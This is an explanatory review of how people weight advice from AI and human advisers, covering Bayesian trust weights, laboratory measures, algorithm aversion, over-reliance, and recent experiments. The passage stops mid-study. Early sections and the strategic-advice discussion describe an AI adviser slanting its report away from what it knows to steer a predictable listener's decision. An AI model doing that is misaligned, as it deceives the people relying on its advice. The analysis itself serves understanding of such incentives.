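# Trust weights in advice from AI: how the weight a decision maker gives a report changes what the adviser has reason to say

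## What a trust weight is

A trust weight is how far a person moves from their own estimate toward an adviser's report, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who expects 100, hears 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 40 units, so the trust weight is 0.75. Psychologists have measured such weights since the 1990s, at first with human advisers and more recently with AI systems. Economists and computer scientists use the same quantity in models of advisers that anticipate the listener's reaction when choosing what to report.

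The weight describes the person who takes the advice, but it also affects what the adviser has reason to say. An adviser that can predict the weight can work out which decision each possible report would lead to. If the adviser's reward depends on that decision, the report that earns the highest reward may differ from what the adviser knows.

Some vocabulary keeps the parties and their numbers apart. The *decision maker* holds a belief, receives a report and makes the final estimate or choice. The *adviser*, an AI system or a human expert, sends the report. The decision maker's belief before hearing anything is the *prior*, and its central value is μ0. The adviser privately holds a *reading*, s, which is information about the true quantity with some error in it. The *report*, m, is what the adviser tells the decision maker, and it is honest when m equals s. With trust weight w, the result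 is

decision = (1 − w)·μ0 + w·m

A weight of 0 leaves the prior standing, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the report.

In the City Manager Game, an online experiment from Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants played a city manager. One of their tasks was to forecast how many applications a municipal grant programme would receive. Suppose the manager expects 100 applications and the adviser's reading is 140 (figures invented for easy arithmetic).

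### The correct weight

How far the manager should move toward an honest report depends on how much she already knows and how accurate the adviser is. Let her prior be a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on μ0 with variance σ0². Variance is the average squared distance from the centre, so a large σ0² means that she knows little. The adviser's reading equals the true number plus noise, which follows a normal distribution centred on zero with variance σ². A small σ² means that the adviser is accurate.

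If she gives an honest report the weight w, her final error is (1 − w) times the error in her prior plus w times the noise in the reading. When these errors are independent of each other, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)²·σ0² + w²·σ²

Raising w shrinks the part that comes from her own ignorance and enlarges the part that comes from the adviser's noise. The sum is smallest where one more step in either direction gains nothing, at (1 − w)·σ0² = w·σ². Solving for w gives the correct weight:

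w* = σ0² / (σ0² + σ²)

This finds the best rule only among weighted averages. But when the prior and the noise are both normal, no other rule does better, because Bayes' rule combines the two bell curves into one centred at exactly (1 − w*)·μ0 + w*·s.

Now give the manager a prior variance of 1,200 (a standard deviation of about 35 applications) and the adviser a noise variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20). Then w* = 1,200/1,600 = 0.75, and the best decision is 0.25·100 + 0.75·140 = 130. Other weights do worse on average:

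| Trust weight | Decision when the report is 140 | Expected squared error over all possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 0.3 | 112 | 624 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 300 |
| 1 | 140 | 400 |

In this example, averaging the two estimates loses as much accuracy as adopting the reading outright. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, by Bednarik and Schultze, compares such policies theoretically. Earlier work had compared only averaging with choosing one of the two estimates, and averaging was more accurate in most situations. The paper adds the weighted mean, which decision makers often use. Small mistakes in the weight add little error, because the added error grows with the square of the mistake. A weight of 0.65 would add only 16 to the minimum squared error of 300.

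The formula assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the manager's. An adviser that learned from the same past grant rounds as the manager will share some of her mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Liu and Sinchaisri write the same rule with the ratio r = σ0²/σ², which makes the weight r/(1 + r). In the grant example r is 3, so the weight is 0.75. They treat trust as perceived precision. Both variances are the decision maker's beliefs, and the model puts no condition on how the adviser arrives at its number. An adviser can therefore exploit the rule, because the manager applies the same weight to whatever figure she hears, honest or not.

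The correct weight is also the standard for judging whether a weight is too low. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) describes 0.5 as a rational weight for advice that is independent and well-intentioned, but the formula gives 0.5 only when σ0² equals σ². *Context of advice* makes the same objection, that equal weighting is right only if the adviser is exactly as reliable as the person's own first estimate. It adds that many experiments are reported in too little detail to calculate a reference value. So the typical laboratory finding of about 0.3 does not by itself show that people undervalue advice, and 0.5 would be too low for someone whose AI adviser is far more accurate than they are.

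### Trust, trustworthiness and honesty

Trust questionnaires measure an attitude, for example by asking participants how far they agree with the statement "I trust the agent". The trust weight describes behaviour, which can differ from that attitude. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which the two went together and others in which they did not. In one, people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and their stated trust differed so much from their use of its answers that the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". Pescetelli and Yeung recorded both measures for this reason in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2019). Their participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, heard a virtual adviser and answered again. At intervals,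 they also rated how reliable each adviser was.

An adviser's trustworthiness depends on how accurate its readings are and whether it passes them on faithfully. The correct weight, w*, also depends on the listener. If the same adviser, with its noise variance of 400, reports to a veteran manager whose own prior variance is only 100, w* drops from 0.75 to 0.2. Similarly, *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the low weights people actually give advice to confidence in their first answer combined with little trust in the advice.

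A choice to follow or reject advice carries much less information than a weight. Suppose the manager will hire an extra reviewer if she expects more than 120 applications. If her own estimate is 100 and the advice is 140, she hires at any weight above 0.5, so an observer who sees only the hiring decision cannot distinguish a weight of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Love and colleagues criticize yes-or-no tasks in general for this reason. Counting how often a person follows the advice helps somewhat but misses how trust varies from one trial to the next. A confidence scale recovers some of the missing information. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and then did both again. Someone who keeps the same answer but feels less sure of it has given the advice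 some weight.

A trust weight also differs from the probability that the adviser is honest. In the grant example, the manager is certain that the adviser is honest, and her weight is 0.75 rather than 1 only because the report is noisy. Suppose instead that she doubts its motives and, after hearing 140, thinks there is a one in five chance that the figure is unrelated to the truth. Her estimate is 130 if the report is honest and 100 if it is worthless, so she settles on 0.8·130 + 0.2·100 = 124, which corresponds to a trust weight of 0.6.

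A different manager never questions the adviser's honesty but estimates its noise variance at 800 instead of 400. Her correct weight is 1,200/2,000 = 0.6, and she too settles on 124. Neither the numbers 100, 140 and 124 nor the formula for w can distinguish the two managers. Yet a more accurate adviser would reassure the manager who worries about noise but not the one who worries about motive. Research on advice recognises this difference. Bonaccio's *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making* treated an adviser's expertise and its intentions as separate influences and studied both in one experiment.

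### Weights on estimates, probabilities and log-odds

The grant forecast applies the weight to an estimate, combining 100 and 140 into 130. Other decisions depend on the probability of an event, and in those the weight can be applied in more than one way.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the grant fund will run out of money, and the adviser warns of a shortfall. Such warnings come before 72% of shortfalls and in 2% of years without one, so a warning is 36 times as likely if a shortfall is coming. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 36 gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

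Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a decision maker who goes only part of the way from the prior to that answer:

belief = (1 − α)·prior + α·Bayesian posterior

After the warning, the Bayesian posterior probability of a shortfall is 90%. A manager with α = 1 accepts it in full, and one with α = 0 ignores the warning and stays at the prior of 20%. At α = 0.5, the manager believes in a shortfall with probability 0.5·20% + 0.5·90% = 55%.

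The weight can instead act on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of 36 to the prior log-odds, and a manager with weight β adds only β times as much. With β = 0.5, the factor of 36 shrinks to its square root, 6. Odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, so her belief is 60%.

The choice between weighting probabilities and weighting log-odds matters more for rare events than the difference between 55% and 60% suggests. If the prior is 1% and a report would move a Bayesian to 50%, giving the report half weight yields 25.5% on probabilities and about 9% on log-odds.

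The two forms also differ in how far evidence can move a belief. With α = 0.5 and a prior of 20%, no warning, however reliable, can raise the manager's belief above 60%. If she sets money aside only when the risk reaches 70%, the adviser cannot get her to do it. Pan and colleagues show that, for a decision with a single threshold, a warning can change the decision only if α is at least (threshold − prior)/(1 − prior), which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 here. A positive weight on log-odds sets no such limit, because strong enough evidence can still bring the belief arbitrarily close to certainty.

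A weight of 1 means different things for estimates and for probabilities or log-odds, so a number taken from one model is easy to misread in another. On an estimate, w = 1 means adopting the adviser's noise along with its information, so the correct weight can be below 1, as in the grant example, where it was 0.75. On probabilities and log-odds, Bayes' rule has already allowed for the adviser's errors, including the 2% of false alarms. The correct α for an honest adviser of known accuracy is therefore 1, and a decision maker who uses 0.75 under-reacts to the report.

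### Weight of advice, the laboratory measure

Researchers measure trust weights with the judge-adviser method, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge", meaning the decision maker, answers a question alone, then sees an adviser's answer, then answers again. From the three numbers the experimenter calculates the *weight of advice*, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits to Harvey and Fischer:

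weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the method. Students first answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. They then saw each question again with their own earlier answer and an adviser's estimate, which the computer had drawn from a pool of 50 answers by other people. They never learned the correct dates, but they earned a bonus for each final estimate with a smaller error than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. In Yaniv's sample question, the student has answered 1905 and the adviser 1830, a difference of 75 years. A final answer of 1880 would be 25 years closer to the adviser's estimate, giving a weight of advice of 25/75, or one third.

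The ratio equals w if the initial estimate is the centre of the person's prior and the person takes a weighted average. Even then, the measure has several faults. The most obvious is that it is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small changes in the final estimate produce large changes in the ratio. A manager who starts at 100, hears 102 and settles on 105 scores 2.5, but if she settles on 98 she scores −1.

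Researchers often drop such cases or truncate them, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Yaniv treated the measure as well defined only when the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice, as it did in over 95% of cases. Liu and Sinchaisri discarded rounds in which the advice and the first forecast were less than five units apart and truncated the rest, then tried other cut-offs and found that the averages hardly changed. But a decision maker who suspects that a report is slanted may deliberately move her answer away from it, and truncation then gives her a weight of 0, as if she had ignored the report.

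*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it. Keeping the first estimate gives a weight of advice of zero. But close advice also made people more confident in their final answer, so they had used it in a way that the ratio doesn't measure.

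Average weights can also be misleading. Love and colleagues describe a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. The person's mean weight is 0.3, but they never move only part of the way toward the advice, so an adviser that expected a weight of 0.3 every time would mispredict every response.

The method of averaging can also change the result. In the City Manager Game, Liu and Sinchaisri calculated two weights from the same rounds of advice from an "enterprise AI". They got 0.65 by fitting a single weight to all the rounds together, which makes rounds with a wide gap between forecast and advice count for more. They got 0.38 by averaging the ratios, first within each participant and then across participants. Suppose a participant ignores advice that is 10 units from their forecast in one round, and moves 70 units towards advice that is 100 units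 away in another. The average of the two ratios is 0.35, but the single fitted weight is 0.69. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, raise several technical objections of this kind to ratio measures and propose weights from a regression model instead.

### What an incentive is for an AI system

An AI adviser has an incentive when its training or its operator rewards some reports more than others, whether or not the system has anything like desires. The reward may favour accurate decisions or something else. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser steers the decision towards a target that can be the true number or an institution's own goal. Pan and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud. The platform cares about buyers' trust in the whole market, while each merchant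 weighs the risk of fraud against the cost of checking an order.

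## How much weight people give to AI advice

An adviser has to predict how far the listener will move toward its advice in order to choose the report that best serves its goals. In experiments with mostly human advisers, people move a little over a third of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. Results for AI advisers vary more. People sometimes give an algorithm more weight than a person and sometimes less, and even trained professionals misjudge how much an AI prediction adds to what they already know.

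### Egocentric discounting

People tend to give their own estimate more weight than someone else's, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. Yaniv argues that they do this because they know the reasons behind their own answer but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) added that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice from an average adviser than to the chance of good advice. Yaniv's account fits the finding that people take more advice when they say they know little about a subject or when the question is hard.

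Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed this research in 2006 and called for meta-analyses once enough studies existed. Bailey and colleagues later did one, pooling 346 average weights from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found a mean weight of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. They searched the literature in February 2020, so this figure predates conversational AI.

The interval is narrow because it describes only the overall mean, and averages in individual experimental conditions varied far more. Bailey and colleagues report variances of 0.012 within studies and 0.015 between them, which together give a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the conditions' true averages follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.07 and 0.71. Both of Liu and Sinchaisri's figures for their enterprise AI, 0.38 and 0.65, fall inside that range. An adviser that assumed 0.39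 for every audience would often be badly wrong.

The true mean may be below 0.39. The published results were lopsided in a way that suggests studies that found low weights are missing. Truncation also raises the average, because it records a move away from the advice as a weight of zero.

The description of the adviser has the clearest effect on how much weight people give the advice. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for descriptions that suggested good advice, such as "expert" or the average of many earlier participants. The difference between 0.32 and 0.37 is uncertain. It was significant in the main regression (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues treat the two groups as equal in their discussion. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture had no detectable effect. The accuracy of the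 advice predicted the weight when tested alone, but they left it out of the joint analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the results.

Even the weight of 0.48 that people give apparent experts is too low when the expert is more accurate than the listener, as in the grant example. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people respond to an adviser's reliability, past accuracy, confidence and expertise, but often ignore or underweight valuable advice.

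The loss from giving advice too little weight grows with the number of advisers. Yaniv et al. (2012) found that people give other opinions about the same total weight however many there are. Suppose the manager's own forecast and each colleague's forecast have an error variance of 400, with independent errors. If she gives a single colleague's forecast a weight of 0.3, her expected squared error is 232, while equal weights would reduce it to 200. If she hears four colleagues and gives their average the same 0.3, her expected squared error is 205, while an equal average of all five forecasts would reduce it to 80.

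### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people discount algorithms more than they discount other people. Both predate conversational AI.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularised the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015. Participants in their five studies watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make forecasts, both or neither. They then chose whose later forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. As Antoniou (2025) summarises the pattern in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, people abandon an algorithm after it errs, even when its mistakes are fewer than a human's or no worse.

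*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the weight of advice instead. In most of its six experiments, participants made a numerical estimate, saw advice and revised their answer. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved further towards it than those who believed the same advice came from people. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who make forecasts for a living. The paper also cites older work by Dijkstra and others, in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a human. This preference remained after people saw the system err, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 result.

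Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare different things. Suppose a person gives other people's estimates a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's a weight of 0.4. She appreciates algorithms in Logg and colleagues' sense. But if her weights reflect how accurate she thinks each source is, a weight below 0.5 means she still trusts her own forecast more, so she will pick herself if she has to stake a bonus on one or the other. If the correct weight is 0.75, she also underuses the algorithm, despite preferring it to other people.

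The other big difference between the studies is participants' experience with the algorithm. Participants in the aversion studies had often watched it fail, while those in the appreciation studies mostly judged it by its label. People may assume that advice labeled as coming from an algorithm is accurate, but seeing the algorithm make errors can destroy that assumption.

Antoniou separates two reasons for rejecting an algorithm's work. In the model, an evaluator approves work when its expected quality is at least c, a threshold that represents distaste for the source. The evaluator may expect lower quality from algorithms or set a higher c for them. As information about the quality of the work becomes more precise, the initial expectation matters less, but the distaste remains. In terms of the trust weight, doubts about accuracy act like a larger noise variance σ², and a good track record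 should remove them. Antoniou cites an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) in which information about an algorithm's performance made people rely on it more, although they still underused it.

Antoniou then tested whether people are averse to answers from conversational AI. Participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, believing that either human economists or AI chatbots had written them. They did not systematically favour the answers they believed were human. But judging an answer doesn't require acting on it, so the result is weak evidence of how much weight participants would give a chatbot's advice in their own decisions.

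### What the meta-analyses reconcile

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans only if they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and they see no need for treatment tailored to the individual. Estimating a quantity from data can meet both conditions, but medical advice may fail the second even if patients accept that the AI is accurate.

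The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case, and lower about 64% of the time in the second.

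The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the results into four groups. After the removal of eight outliers, the average preference for AI was:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than humans | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Capability is therefore not enough if the AI does not fit the task. In the top row, appreciation changes to aversion when people want personal treatment. Sorting the tasks by how much logical reasoning and emotion they involved worked less well. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts on both, and no combination that used these ratings significantly predicted appreciation.

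The dataset includes both the 2015 aversion paper and the 2019 appreciation paper. The framework fits them if watching an algorithm fail makes people think it is less capable, although comparing different kinds of task cannot test that directly. The framework also predicts individual studies poorly. Even in the favourable top-left group, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could find mild aversion.

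The data are a limited guide to the weight people now give AI advice, because the included articles run only to 2022, before conversational AI became widespread. The studies also mix attitudes with behaviour, and appreciation was stronger in attitudes, so a favourable rating of AI advice may overstate how far it will shift someone's judgement.

A second meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones when they did not have to act on them, but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt distant or had little personal relevance.

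This distinction helps explain Antoniou's null result, since the participants in that study were bystanders. It also means an adviser cannot infer its trust weight from a satisfaction survey.

### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

To judge whether a decision maker uses advice well, a researcher needs to know the correct response to it, not just which adviser the decision maker prefers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared professional radiologists' responses to AI predictions with the responses implied by Bayes' rule. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw contextual information that the AI did not have.

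The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not, on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs: they gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own information. One of the trial's two registry entries, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, lists dates from January to May 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

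Assuming independence is a mistake because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image, and a shadow that misleads one may well mislead the other. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake "correlation neglect". In their model, the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the human already knows.

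An invented case shows how the two errors interact. Before looking at an image, a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a suspicious pattern that is three times as likely with the disease as without it. This raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The AI flags 60% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. If she knew nothing else, a flag would multiply the odds by 6.

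But suppose that, among patients whose images already look suspicious to her, the AI flags 80% of the diseased and 40% of the healthy. A flag should then only double this patient's odds of disease. A clear result should divide them by 3, because the AI clears 20% of the diseased patients and 60% of the healthy ones. The next table compares the correct beliefs with those of a radiologist who assumes independence, and with those of one who also gives the AI half weight on log-odds.

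| How the radiologist updates from 43% | AI flags disease | AI gives a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of Bayes' rule | 60% | 20% |
| Assumes independence | 82% | 25% |
| Assumes independence and gives half weight | 65% | 33% |

When the AI agrees with her, the two errors largely cancel, because assuming independence makes her too confident and giving the AI low weight brings her back near the correct answer. When the AI disagrees, both errors keep her too close to her first impression. Teaching her to give the AI full weight without correcting her assumption of independence would improve her belief after a clear result, but after a flag it would raise her belief from 65% to 82%, when the correct figure is 60%.

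Overconfidence in their own information can lead people to give AI advice too little weight, even if they don't distrust the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), a follow-up study of fact-checking, found that people under-respond to AI more because they overrate the precision of their own information than because they underrate the AI. In the grant example, the correct weight is 0.75, but a manager who wrongly thinks her own forecast is as accurate as the adviser's gives the advice only 0.5. More evidence about the adviser's accuracy would not correct this mistake, because she can make it even when she knows exactly how accurate the adviser is.

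These errors change how much work an organisation should hand over to AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a human or to the AI instead of combining them. In the fact-checking work, the best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction. Showing people those predictions added negligible benefit beyond automating the confident cases.

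### A constant weight where cases differ

The radiologists made the same kinds of error across cases, but a person can also choose a weight that is right on average and still go wrong in nearly every case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied people who sometimes knew something that a forecasting algorithm did not. They hypothesized that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they have useful private information, and called this *naïve advice-weighting*.

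Suppose an algorithm predicts 100 grant applications based on past rounds. The city manager would have guessed 80 from the same figures, but she also knows that a neighbouring city has just closed its own programme, which will bring her 40 more applications, so she forecasts 120. If the algorithm's estimate from past figures is more accurate than hers, the best forecast is its 100 plus her 40, or 140. She can't get to 140 by averaging the two forecasts, since any average lies between 100 and 120, and a weight of 0.5 on each gives 110.

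In the next round she has no special knowledge. The algorithm predicts 100, she guesses 80, and the best forecast is 100. She again gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 and settles on 90. By using the same weight in both rounds, she relied on the algorithm too much when she knew something valuable and too little when she did not.

The laboratory measure also fails to detect the better strategy. If the manager starts at 120, sees the algorithm's figure of 100 and sensibly settles on 140, her weight of advice is −1. Truncation changes this to 0, even though she based her answer on the algorithm's figure.

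Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong first ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions at hand. They confirmed the bias towards a constant weight and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Showing participants which features the algorithm used, even without revealing how it combined them, cut prediction error by 25%. In a third experiment, steering participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for what they privately knew cut the error by 34%.

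The first remedy works because the manager cannot tell what her own knowledge adds until she knows what information the algorithm has used. Radiologists face a similar problem when they judge how much an AI prediction overlaps with what they have seen themselves.

Someone who gives every prediction half weight is also easy to predict, like the naive decision maker in models of strategic advice, who applies a fixed weight to each report as if it were honest. But the participants used a forecasting algorithm that had no stake in their answers, so their behaviour does not show that they would keep the same weight if they suspected the advice was slanted.

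### Stated trust and money given away

Forecasting algorithms and image classifiers return a prediction. A chatbot can also give reasons, answer questions and respond to objections, which might change how much people trust it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

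Participants who got advice were told whether their adviser would be a human or a chatbot. They rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing. The chatbot used an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human, and it more often shared facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendations.

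The donations did not follow the ratings. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Among those who received advice, the amount they had planned to give before the conversation was by far the best predictor of their final donation.

The claim in the paper's full title, that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, is stronger than this evidence supports. The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval for the effect of the chatbot, compared with no advice, from about £10 less to £1 more. The study therefore cannot exclude a drop of several pounds, which would matter on a £30 donation. In the paper's Bayesian analysis, the data are only 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as if it had one. The evidence that chatbot and human advice led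 to equal donations is somewhat stronger, at 5.2 to 1.

Another complication is that only 64% of the participants who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human, although the researchers had promised that there was no deception. When Maier and colleagues repeated the main analyses with only the believers, donations still did not differ and participants still trusted the chatbot more.

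Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict how they used the advice. So an operator that selects an AI adviser for high trust ratings may get a system that people like more without giving its advice more weight.

Maier and colleagues offer a different explanation for their result, which is that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it had accommodated the participant's point of view. This accommodation makes it hard to estimate the trust weight from the donations. A participant who plans to give £35 and hears a suggestion of £36 will donate about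 the same amount whether her weight on the advice is 0 or 1.

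## Whether people follow AI advice only when it is right

A person's average trust weight is a poor measure of how well she uses advice, because it does not show which advice she followed. Suppose an AI adviser disagrees with each of two city managers on 100 occasions about whether a grant round needs an extra reviewer. The answer is always yes or no, so one side is right each time. With each manager, the adviser is right 75 times. Each manager switches to the adviser's answer 60 times and keeps her own 40 times. If a switch counts as a weight of 1 and a refusal as 0, both managers have an average trust weight of 0.6.

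One manager switches to the adviser's answer 60 times, always when the adviser is right, while another switches 60% of the time whether the adviser is right or wrong.

| | Adviser right (75 cases) | Adviser wrong (25 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | Selective 60, indiscriminate 45 | Selective 0, indiscriminate 15 |
| Rejects the advice | Selective 15, indiscriminate 30 | Selective 25, indiscriminate 10 |

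*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice (top right), and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice (bottom left). The selective manager gets the right answer in 85 cases and the indiscriminate manager in 55.

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a definition from Schemmer and colleagues that requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The indiscriminate manager does not meet this requirement even in the 45 cases where she follows right advice, because she would have followed wrong advice just as often.

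A high rate of over-reliance can come from carelessness or from sensible use of a good adviser whose errors the decision maker cannot spot. If the indiscriminate manager cannot tell good advice from bad, her best policy is to follow the adviser every time. That would raise her score from 55 to 75, but it would also raise her cases of over-reliance from 15 to 25.

### How researchers count reliance

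The example includes only disagreements. If we add 100 rounds in which the selective manager and the adviser agree from the start, with both right in 80 and both wrong in 20, those 20 shared errors count as over-reliance under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Her over-reliance rate rises from zero to 20 out of 45, or 44%, although the advice never led her to change a right answer to a wrong one.

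Ten of the 22 experiments count in this way, and ten use a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which leaves out cases where the person and the adviser agreed from the start. It reports how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to right advice, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it against wrong advice. The selective manager scores 80% on the first measure and 100% on the second, and the indiscriminate manager scores 60% and 40%.

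The other two experiments measure how far the technology dominates the user, and their labels differ again. Dropping a wrong answer for the AI's right one is appropriate reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. Rates of over-reliance from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each paper counted.

The experiments also leave gaps. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight specifically measured under-reliance. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most asked for a choice with one known right answer, which is a better test of advice from a classifier than from a chatbot, whose reply may be partly right. Few followed people for long enough to see whether their reliance changed with experience.

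### Richer displays and indiscriminate agreement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use AI advice better when they can see more of the basis for it. In a preregistered experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave its verdict on every listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them.

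One group saw only the AI's verdict. Other groups also saw a written explanation, the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical data, or all of these. Accuracy was higher in the group that saw everything (66.9%) than in the group that saw only the verdict (61.8%). The next table shows each outcome as a share of all trials.

| | AI right (75% of trials) | AI wrong (25% of trials) |
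|---|---|---|
| Followed, bare verdict | 50.8% | 14.1% |
| Followed, full display | 58.0% | 16.1% |
| Overrode, bare verdict | 24.2% | 10.9% |
| Overrode, full display | 17.0% | 8.9% |

People followed right advice 67.8% of the time with the bare verdict and 77.4% with the full display. But they also followed wrong advice more often, with the rate rising from about 56% to about 65%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 12 percentage points with the bare verdict and 13 with the full display. Accuracy improved because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right on only 25% of the listings and people had still followed its advice at these rates, the full display would have lowered accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

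None of the groups did as well as the AI alone, which would have scored 75%.

The evidence is weaker for wrong advice than for right advice, because only a quarter of the trials had wrong advice. Responses to wrong advice did not differ significantly across the four groups. But when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups that saw separate photo and data verdicts, participants in those groups overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for everyone else (p = 0.040).

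When the separate verdicts agreed, participants took this as a reason to follow the AI, although it was no more accurate in those cases. The error is understandable, since outside the experiment, agreement between two kinds of evidence is often a sign that they are right. It is harder to explain why visible disagreement had no effect on their decisions.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Many experiments force participants to choose an answer. In real life, people can also decline to answer, which protects them from acting on a guess. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice changes how often people decline to answer.

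Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

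Later experiments added financial incentives. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so participants gained on average by answering only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In Study 3, with 843 participants, a reminder of this rule appeared before every question. The share of wrong answers below is calculated by subtracting the other two columns from 100%.

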